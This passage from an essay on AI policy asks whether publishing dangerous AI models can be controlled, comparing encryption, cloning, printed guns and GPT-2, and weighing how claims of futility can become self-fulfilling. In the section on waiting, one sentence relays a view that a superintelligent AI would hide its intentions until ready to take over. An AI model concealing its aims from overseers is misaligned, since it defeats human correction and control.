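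But the appeals court later withdrew that opinion, as the IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice* records, and other judges sided with the government. One dismissed a case brought by Philip Karn, who could legally export a book of encryption code but not a disk of the same code. The Bernstein case may have helped to win one concession. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* notes that the final rules freed source code that authors published without charging royalties. Industry and privacy groups had also criticised an earlier draft for not doing so.

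Activists made the export rules on encryption look absurd. In 1995 MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book, in a typeface that scanners could read, and three years later a Swiss company built its own version from a printed copy of the code. Because PGP was already available, a later ban on strong encryption could not have kept it from people who badly wanted it. But most people never used PGP. They got encryption when companies built it into browsers and, later, phones, which the export rules had delayed.

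The evidence is strongest for commercial pressure. One think tank estimated that the government's policy would cost the American economy between $35 billion and $96 billion by 2002. The German company Brokat won half the European market for internet banking software after it offered banks stronger encryption than American browsers could. By 1999, 257 members of the House of Representatives, well over half, were sponsoring a bill to relax the export rules.

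For *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, Jarvis and Martin interviewed people involved in the dispute and concluded that key escrow failed mainly because the industry argued that it would limit American companies' growth abroad. Only about a fifth of the 55 people they approached agreed to take part, and Jarvis and Martin warn that some of those who did may have been defending their own records. Their conclusion probably also applies to the export rules, which the administration was using to promote key escrow.

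The obstacle was therefore mainly political, though technical limits made it worse. Because foreign products were available, American companies could argue that the rules cost them sales without protecting anyone. The government could have kept slowing the spread for some years, but Congress was no longer willing to accept the drawbacks.

The happy ending says little about AI models that could help someone design a pathogen, because encryption mostly protects the people who use it.

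### Human cloning

In February 1997, scientists at the Roslin Institute in Scotland announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from a cell of an adult ewe. They put the cell's genetic material into an egg emptied of its own and implanted the embryo in another sheep. Of 277 eggs treated this way, only one produced a live lamb.

Many people expected a cloned human to follow. The Princeton biologist Lee Silver argued in his 1997 book *Remaking Eden* that the global market would decide how people used new reproductive technologies, whatever governments wanted. The Chicago physicist Richard Seed announced that he would clone a person before Congress could forbid it. In 2001 two fertility doctors, Severino Antinori and Panayiotis Zavos, said they hoped to produce a cloned baby within about two years. In December 2002 a company linked to a religious movement that believes aliens created humanity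 claimed to have produced one, but it never offered proof.

Governments reacted quickly. President Clinton barred federal funding for human cloning within two weeks of the news about Dolly, and the Council of Europe opened a treaty banning it for signature in January 1998. Dozens of countries now ban human cloning. But the United States has never passed a national ban, and the United Nations managed only a non-binding declaration in 2005, because governments could not agree whether to also ban cloning embryos for research.

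Almost thirty years after Dolly, nobody is known to have cloned a person. Patchy laws are at most part of the reason. Cloning primates is also difficult. In 2018, researchers in Shanghai announced the first monkeys cloned by Dolly's method. They had implanted 79 embryos in 21 surrogate mothers to get two healthy infants, both cloned from fetal cells. Two infants cloned from adult cells died soon after birth. Few women would accept such odds, and most infertile couples have better options. Dolly's creators also opposed cloning people, so the leading experts were not racing to do it.

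Scientists' disapproval might not have been enough to prevent human cloning if cloning had been easier. In 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls before birth, although most scientists agreed that nobody should try it yet. Gene editing needed only ordinary fertility treatment and a fairly simple laboratory technique. A court later sentenced him to three years in prison, but the twins had already been born.

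### Downloadable guns

In May 2013 Cody Wilson, a law student in Texas, fired a mostly plastic pistol that he had made with a 3D printer, and published the design. He told the BBC that technology had made it impossible for governments to keep people from owning firearms. People downloaded the files more than 100,000 times in two days. The State Department then told him to take them down, citing the same arms export rules that it had once applied to encryption. He complied, but copies were already on file-sharing sites.

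Wilson sued, and in 2018 the Trump administration agreed to let him publish the files. Several states challenged the agreement in court, and a judge blocked it. Rules issued in 2020 require anyone posting ready-to-print gun files online to have a licence from the Commerce Department, but people still share such files widely.

The guns themselves are easier to control. CFG compares the spread of AI models with that of printed firearms, but a person who downloads a gun file still has to make the gun. Most durable designs need some metal parts, and all need ammunition. In 2014 a Japanese court sentenced a man to two years in prison for printing guns. Since 2022, American rules have treated many kits for assembling guns at home as firearms, so sellers must add serial numbers and check buyers' backgrounds. The Supreme Court upheld those rules in March 2025.

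Home-made guns have become more common all the same. The US firearms bureau reported that police recovered about 27,500 suspected home-made guns in 2023, up from about 1,600 in 2017. Most of these probably came from kits. Everytown for Gun Safety, which campaigns for stricter gun laws, found that about 20 American police departments recovered roughly 30 printed guns in 2020 and more than 300 in 2024. Printed guns are still a tiny share of the guns that police seize, perhaps because American criminals can easily get ordinary ones. They matter more where other guns are scarce. In Myanmar, rebels used them against the military government that took power in 2021.

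Wilson was right that governments could not recall the files, but he has so far been wrong about the consequences, since most countries with strict gun laws still have few guns.

### GPT-2

An early case from AI is GPT-2, the language model that OpenAI released in stages in 2019. It could write several fairly convincing paragraphs, and OpenAI feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. OpenAI published a version with 124 million parameters in February, larger versions in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. It acknowledged from the start that other researchers could reproduce its work, and said the delay would give people time to discuss the risks.

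Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, trained his own copy and planned to publish it that summer. After talking to OpenAI and others, he decided not to, partly to support a habit of caution with more dangerous models. In August two graduates of Brown University published a copy made with about $50,000 of cloud computing. OpenAI's restraint had kept a model of that size from the public for about six months. In November OpenAI said it had found no strong evidence of misuse.

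People often remember GPT-2 as a false alarm, which is a fair criticism of OpenAI's estimate of the danger but little evidence about whether withholding a model works. OpenAI also kept its successor, GPT-3, closed. GPT-3 cost far more to train, and Meta didn't offer researchers the weights of a model of similar size until two years after GPT-3 was announced in May 2020. Withholding a model delayed copying for longer when fewer people could afford to copy it.

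### What separates the cases

| Technology | Prediction | Date | Horizon | Outcome | Main obstacle to control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Kennedy: 15 or 20 nuclear states | 1963 | 1975 | Seven, counting India | None decisive, since few states wanted the bomb enough |
| Encryption | National Research Council: wide private use | 1996 | "Long run" | Correct | Political, made worse by technical limits |
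| Human cloning | Antinori and Zavos: a cloned baby | 2001 | About two years | No proven case | None decisive, since cloning is hard and few people want it |
| Printed guns | Wilson: states cannot keep people from owning guns | 2013 | Immediate | Files spread widely, guns much less | Self-inflicted at first, then technical for the files |
| GPT-2 | OpenAI: others could reproduce it | 2019 | None given | Public copy within six months | Technical, because copying was cheap, then self-inflicted |

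Copying matters most when the file is all a user needs. PGP works on any computer, but someone with a gun design still has to build the weapon, and someone with a scientific paper on cloning still needs eggs, a clinic and a surrogate mother. Published AI models are closer to PGP, though the largest ones also need expensive hardware. The Swiss company could rebuild PGP from a book, but rebuilding an unpublished frontier model from a paper would take thousands of chips.

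Demand may matter even more. Every bank and online shop needed encryption, so controls on it hurt many honest and influential customers, while hardly anyone needed to clone a person. General-purpose AI is also in wide demand, so a ban on all open models would face opposition similar to that against encryption controls. Far fewer people want help making a pathogen, so controls on that capability alone would be easier to sustain.

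Governments also find it easier to control what they can see. Inspectors can look for a uranium plant or a large AI training site, but not for someone copying a program or printing a gun in a garage.

What the leading experts wanted also affected whether these technologies spread. Dolly's creators did not want to clone people, but many leading cryptographers wanted everyone to have encryption, and Wilson published his gun to prove a point. AI companies disagree about whether to publish their models, and a few willing publishers are enough to spread one.

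### Forgotten failures and quiet restraint

Lists of unstoppable technologies tend to include only the ones that spread. Discover Magazine's *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?*, by an ethicist who finds the inevitability argument misleading, describes how supporters of that argument compare AI's sceptics to the hand weavers who resisted mechanical looms. People remember the looms because they spread, but few remember the passenger airships that enthusiasts once expected to fill the skies. People may never hear of a technology that somebody quietly decided not to build.

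Selective memory can make such predictions seem much more reliable than they are. Suppose people called 100 technologies unstoppable, and 40 of them spread. If later generations remember 90 percent of the 40 that spread and 20 percent of the 60 that didn't, they will remember 36 correct predictions and 12 wrong ones. They will conclude that such predictions come true 75 percent of the time, when the real figure is 40 percent.

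The research group AI Impacts has tried to find some of the missing cases. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for technologies that somebody could have expected to profit from but gave up because of harm to others, which excludes projects that failed or became unprofitable. The researchers also record how much value the person or organisation gave up and why.

One example is geoengineering, or deliberately altering the climate. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that it could be worth between $1 trillion and $10 trillion a year by mid-century. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project*, also draws on studies of nuclear power and of human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. This last example suggests that restraint is not always wise, since such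 trials might have produced covid vaccines sooner.

These cases show that people sometimes resist valuable technologies, but not how often. The researchers looked for examples of restraint, so their collection probably makes it seem more common than it is, while a list of successful inventions would make it seem rarer. It is also hard to know why someone did not build something, since a government may credit its ethics for a decision it made to save money. And people may still build a technology after resisting it for thirty years.

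Secrecy can also hide failures of control. South Africa built nuclear weapons without announcing them, and someone who cloned a child illegally would have good reason to keep quiet.

A fairer test would record predictions when people make them, with a deadline for each, and then check them all. The nuclear forecasts come closest to this because intelligence agencies kept their old estimates. For most other technologies, including AI, nobody has kept such a record for long.

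## Whether saying that control is impossible helps to make it so

Comparing old predictions with what happened is a fair test only if the predictions did not change the outcome. A forecast that dangerous AI will spread whatever anyone does can influence the people who decide how hard to resist it. If an official hears that every laboratory will eventually publish its models, she might expect less restraint from others and spend less money and political effort on controls. The capability then spreads more easily, and the forecast looks correct. Some warnings have the opposite effect because they frighten people into acting, as Kennedy's warning about nuclear weapons may have done.

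### How a false belief can come true

The sociologist Robert Merton named this process the self-fulfilling prophecy in 1948. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Biggs, 2011) quotes his definition, in which "a false definition of the situation" leads to "a new behavior which makes the originally false conception come true". Merton's example was a bank run. Even a sound bank cannot repay all its depositors at once, because it has lent out most of their money. If a rumour persuades some depositors that the bank is failing, they withdraw their savings, others see this and do the same, and the bank fails.

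Biggs also requires that the people involved misunderstand what happened. The depositors think they escaped from a failing bank and do not realize that they brought it down. British drivers keep left because they expect others to, but Biggs does not count this as a self-fulfilling prophecy because they know that this is the reason.

He also suggests asking whether a different belief would have changed the outcome. A pupil may do well because the teacher expected it and taught her better, or because she was already talented. More confidence in AI controls would not bring back a model that thousands of people have already downloaded, but it might help to control one that only three companies can train.

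Sometimes a belief is only an excuse. Merton thought that white Americans gave Black children poor schools because they believed the children were less intelligent, and that the poor schools then held the children back. Biggs suspects that the belief mostly served to justify hatred and fear, in which case correcting it would not have produced equal schools. A company that profits from publishing its models may likewise be making an excuse when it calls control futile. Changing its managers' minds might not change what they do, but their claim could still discourage an official who has no stake in the matter.

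The earlier formula for whether a control holds shows how this could happen. Suppose the chance that enough actors try is 0.5 and the chance that they succeed if they do is 0.6, so the control holds with probability 0.30. Officials then wrongly come to believe that the chance of success is only 0.1, and the chance that enough of them try falls to 0.2. The actual chance of success is still 0.6, so the control now holds with probability 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. A false claim about technology has created a political obstacle, and most people who see the control fail will conclude that the claim was true.

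### The futility thesis

The economist Albert Hirschman's *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric* (1988) describes three arguments that people have repeatedly made against political reform since the French Revolution. The perversity thesis is that a reform will achieve the opposite of what its supporters want. The jeopardy thesis is that it will endanger something valuable that society has already achieved. The futility thesis is that it will make only superficial changes. In Hirschman's 1991 book *The Rhetoric of Reaction*, quoted in the blog post *Reactionary rhetoric*, this is the view that attempts at social change will "simply fail to 'make a dent'".

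All three arguments appear in the debate about AI. "You can't export-control the future" is a futility argument. The prediction that restricting American open models would push the world towards Chinese ones is a perversity argument. Narayanan and Kapoor's fear for free research is a jeopardy argument.

Hirschman thought that such rhetoric could be self-fulfilling. In the decades around 1900, many writers scorned parliaments and ordinary voters. If they share the blame for the collapse of democracy in Italy and Germany, he says, they produced "history's most striking instance of the self-fulfilling prophecy". He leaves open whether they do share it, and their influence would be hard to separate from that of a world war and a depression.

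A critical notice in the Mises Review objects that classifying an argument does not refute it. Hirschman himself notes that progressives use the same arguments when they are out of power. The labels are still useful because each argument needs different evidence. Someone who calls a control futile has to show that it makes no difference, whereas someone who says it endangers liberty can accept that it works. Hirschman also points out that it is hard to argue that a measure will both have no effect and do great damage.

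### When confidence decides the outcome

A simple game shows when a discouraging claim can do harm. Suppose two developers each have a model with the same dangerous capability, and each must decide whether to publish the weights without knowing what the other will do. The table gives one developer's payoffs in two versions of the game, and the other developer's payoffs are the same.

| Game | This developer's choice | Payoff if the other withholds | Payoff if the other releases |
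|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination game | Withhold | 4 | 0 |
| Coordination game | Release | 3 | 3 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Withhold | 3 | 0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Release | 4 | 1 |

In the coordination game, the developers do best if both withhold. If a developer thinks the other will withhold with probability p, withholding is worth 4p on average and releasing is worth 3, so withholding is better only if p is above 0.75. At 80 percent confidence, withholding is worth 3.2, so both withhold. If a respected expert then announces that release is inevitable and each developer's confidence falls to 70 percent, withholding is worth only 2.8. Both then release and get 3 instead of 4, although nothing technical has changed.

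The announcement would have made no difference if confidence had fallen from 95 to 85 percent, or from 50 to 40. Confidence is harder to maintain in a larger group. If restraint is worthwhile only when nine other developers all withhold independently, a developer needs to be about 97 percent sure of each of them, because 0.97^9 is about 0.76. Developers in groups that large may seldom be that confident to begin with, in which case another pessimistic speech would do little damage.

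In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer scores one point more by releasing, whatever the other developer does. A speech that changes its beliefs about the other developer therefore doesn't change its best choice. Restraint requires changing the payoffs, for example with a large fine for publishing.

That conclusion holds only if the developers make this choice once, and in practice they face a similar one with every new model. Suppose each withholds its models until the other releases one, and then releases every model from then on. With the payoffs above, continuing to withhold is worthwhile if the chance of another round is at least one in three. Confidence matters again, because a developer that expects its rival to release next time anyway gains nothing by withholding now.

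Real developers and governments probably play different games over different capabilities. Anthropic and OpenAI have both reserved the right to relax some safeguards if rivals do, which suggests that they would prefer restraint if others showed it too, although such statements are easy to make. Two other cases are closer to the prisoner's dilemma: a start-up that gets all the attention by publishing a strong general-purpose model while its rivals stay closed, and a government that expects a secret lead in military AI to win a war.

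Neither the United States nor China would gain much from publishing a model that helps terrorists make a pathogen, and both could suffer. Restraint is therefore most achievable for narrow capabilities that could cause a catastrophe, and claims that control is impossible are likely to do the most harm to agreements on these capabilities.

### Do such claims change what people do?

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, warned that talk of an AI race, as well as an actual race, could encourage developers to neglect safety and make conflict more likely. They gave reasons to expect these effects but did not measure them. They suggested describing AI development in ways that would encourage cooperation instead.

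Policymakers hear that AI is unstoppable, and some repeat it. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analysed 15 hours of testimony from six US Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024. William Dally of Nvidia told senators that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle". Senator Cory Booker used the same image, and Senator Richard Blumenthal said he didn't think a proposed pause in AI development would happen. Leach concludes that the industry's belief in inevitability shaped how senators saw their own role.

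The evidence for that influence is weak. Booker spoke at the first hearing and Dally at the third, so Booker did not get the metaphor from him. Blumenthal's doubts about a pause did not make him give up on control. In September 2023 he and Senator Josh Hawley proposed licensing the developers of the most advanced models, an idea OpenAI's Sam Altman had supported at the first hearing.

Leach also sees a contradiction in industry testimony that AI is inevitable but so fragile that strict rules would stall it. A company can consistently hold both views if it thinks strict American rules would stall advanced AI in the United States while somebody elsewhere built it anyway. But then its argument is that the United States would lose its lead, not that control is futile, and the company needs evidence of how foreign rivals would respond.

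Other recent work examines the language of inevitability without testing its effects. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) finds it in essays by Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, which present human-level AI as where humanity was already heading. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) argues that such stories narrow the range of policies people consider viable. It also finds fatalism among the industry's critics, some of whom regard reform as futile. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces much of the dispute to different views of how technology has developed in the past, which a new benchmark result would not resolve.

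The closest experiment on AI tested how people respond to forecasts of when it will arrive, rather than claims about whether it can be controlled. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang showed people forecasts that put the arrival of transformative AI anywhere from 2026 to 2060. Earlier dates made people slightly more anxious about their jobs but barely changed their support for government responses such as retraining. Frightening messages may not raise support much either. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public engagement, partly because people avoid thinking about death and don't connect the danger with their own lives.

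Climate change is a better test of whether expectations about other people affect effort. *Misperceived Social Norms and Willingness to Act Against Climate Change* (Andre, Boneva and colleagues, 2024) found that 79 percent of Americans thought people should try to fight global warming, but that Americans guessed, on average, that only 61 percent thought so. In an experiment, 6,000 adults divided $450 between themselves and a climate charity, and a randomly chosen few received real money. Telling participants the 79 percent figure raised the average donation by $16, or 6.3 percent. Telling them that 62 percent of Americans were trying to fight global warming raised it by $12. Both messages also increased support for climate policies, with the largest effects among people sceptical of climate change.

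Andre and colleagues describe how a country could get stuck when most people privately want action but hold back because they think others don't want it. Their holding back then confirms everyone else's pessimism. The misperception exists worldwide. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (Powdthavee and Geiger, 2026) cites a survey of 125 countries in which 69 percent of people would give 1 percent of their income to fight climate change, while people thought that only 43 percent would.

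But correcting the misperception does not always help. Powdthavee and Geiger call the evidence mixed, with the best results where the gap is large. A German experiment, published as *Information on public opinion has lasting effects on second-order climate beliefs*, told people how widely others supported climate action. According to the University of Exeter's *Learning about public consensus on climate change does little to boost people’s support for action*, participants still remembered this two weeks later, but it did not change their own policy preferences or intentions. At first they were slightly more likely to think that climate policies could realistically pass, but this effect had faded by the second survey. Carbon Brief's *Correcting climate ‘misperceptions’ may not boost climate action* reports similar doubts and quotes a researcher who attributes the gap to people being bad at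 estimating.

These experiments make the worry about AI plausible but suggest that a single message has a small effect. They tested ordinary citizens, whereas restraint in AI depends on a few executives and officials who have advisers, private information and strong interests. A shift of a few percentage points would matter only for those already close to changing their decision. Repeated messages might have a larger effect, but none of these studies tested what happens when people hear for years that control is impossible.

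Talk of inevitability has not made the American public give up on regulation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* reports that in early 2026, 65 percent of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents. That figure doesn't measure what people think others want, so Americans may still underestimate one another's support for regulation, as they do on climate. Talk of inevitability also did not stop the US government from forcing Anthropic's best models offline in June 2026.

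### The case for waiting

A general worry about pessimism is not a good enough reason to join a campaign that one expects to fail. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Scott Alexander makes a careful case for staying out of the fight over open models. He thinks voters and politicians hate preparing for disasters but react strongly, and often too strongly, once one begins. He concludes that people should use their limited influence to push for early action only where waiting for the first small disaster would be too late.

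Alexander thinks a takeover by superintelligent AI meets that condition, because a clever adversary would hide its intentions until it was ready to win, but that criminals using open models do not. He expects AI-assisted hacking to cause billions of dollars of damage and then provoke a ban, long before it could bring down the internet. He notes that the median bioterrorist attack by a non-state group has killed nobody. AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective, and he thinks two deaths from an AI-assisted anthrax letter would make the government act.

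Alexander himself raises the best objection, which is that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI improves so fast, that perhaps nobody will attempt an attack while AI is still only slightly helpful. Suppose serious attempts occur at random, on average once every two years. If AI takes three years to go from doubling an attack's effectiveness to multiplying it a thousandfold, the chance of no attempt in that time is e^(−1.5), or 22 percent. If it takes one year, the chance is 61 percent. Alexander expects AI to make attempts more frequent as well. With two attempts a year, the chance of no warning in that year falls to 14 percent, which is still high for a catastrophe. He adds that hacking alone would probably get the government's attention.

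A ban imposed after the first attack would stop only later releases, so attackers could keep using the model used in that attack. This is a greater problem with pathogens than with hacking.

Alexander's forecast is less discouraging than a claim that nobody can control open models, because he expects a disaster to overcome the political opposition. He advises people worried about AI to state their prediction honestly and still support good policies that happen to restrict open models. But he predicts that a campaign will fail while advising its most likely supporters not to join, and if they all take his advice, nobody will find out whether the campaign could have succeeded.

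### What if the pessimists are right?

A discouraging claim may be true. A published model cannot be recalled, and people who hide that fact to keep morale up will mislead those who need to prepare. Suppose a programme to secure hospitals costs $1 billion and would prevent $5 billion of damage if a hacking capability spread. It is worth the money if the chance of spread is above 20 percent. If that chance is really 70 percent but officials have convinced themselves it is 10 percent, they will reject a programme with an expected benefit of $3.5 billion. Too much optimism about control can therefore be as expensive as too much pessimism, which is one reason Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to invest in resilience.

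Technological determinism is the view that technology follows its own course and shapes society more than people's choices shape it. This would explain why some technologies spread even when many people would prefer that they did not. Many historians and sociologists reject the view because in any detailed history they find people with competing aims making decisions. Early bicycles, for instance, came in many designs, and nothing guaranteed that the modern one would become standard.

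Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who now works at Google DeepMind, argued in his 2015 paper *On Technological Determinism* that both sides can be right at different scales. People have real choices from year to year, but military and economic competition limits where those choices can lead. A society may reject a useful technology, but if its rivals become richer or stronger by adopting it, it will eventually have to copy them or risk domination. Japan largely shut out foreigners for more than two centuries. After American warships forced it to open its ports in 1854, it adopted Western industry and weapons within a few decades. Japanese leaders chose each reform, but refusing would have left the country at the mercy of stronger powers.

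Dafoe also points out that the main ideas behind neural networks were decades old before computers became cheap enough to make them useful. After that, any doctoral student could experiment with those ideas, so somebody would probably have made the breakthrough soon afterwards.

This is the strongest general argument for expecting AI itself to spread. It applies much less well to publishing dangerous models, because competition rewards having a powerful technology, not giving it to everyone. A country gains no military strength by helping foreign criminals make a virus, and a company may earn more by keeping its best model private. The theory also concerns long periods, so even if it is right about the next thirty years, a two-year delay could still be possible, and that may be what defenders need.

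Katja Grace, a co-founder of AI Impacts, responded to a wider claim of inevitability in her December 2022 essay *Let's think about slowing down AI*. She thought that many people worried about AI had dismissed slowing it down without considering it much. She argued that societies have often delayed or refused valuable technologies, and that slowing AI does not have to depend on a single global agreement, since researchers, companies and governments can each take smaller steps.

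Grace also questioned whether AI development is an arms race. In an ordinary arms race, each side is better off building weapons whatever the other does. But if an unsafe AI would kill its makers along with everyone else, a developer gains nothing by building it first and has a selfish reason to slow down even if its rival does not. This argument depends on how dangerous the developer thinks its own system is. It would not persuade an executive who thinks the system is safe, or one who expects open models to cause crime but not catastrophe.

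### How to state a pessimistic forecast

A forecaster can be honest about bad odds without suggesting that effort is pointless. The forecaster might estimate a 15 percent chance that before 2028 the United States will forbid publishing models with an expert virologist's skills, rather than say that nobody can stop open models. The forecaster could add that the main obstacle is industry opposition, and that a serious AI-assisted attack would raise the chance to 60 percent. A senator who hears this learns what would have to change and can decide whether to help change it. Likewise, an executive who says that dangerous models will inevitably become public should also say whether the company intends to publish one.

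Even a careful forecast can discourage people. In the coordination game, a developer who learns that the true chance of restraint by its rival is 70 percent will release its model. Hiding the figure would be dishonest, but the forecaster can also say what would make restraint worthwhile at those odds. For example, a government could pay developers who withhold a dangerous model while a rival releases one. If this raised the payoff for restraint alone from 0 to 1, withholding would be worth 4 × 0.7 + 1 × 0.3 = 3.1, slightly more than releasing. The United States dealt with bank runs in much the same way, by insuring deposits from 1934 rather than forbidding people to say that banks might fail. Most people who hear such a rumour can now safely leave their money where it is.
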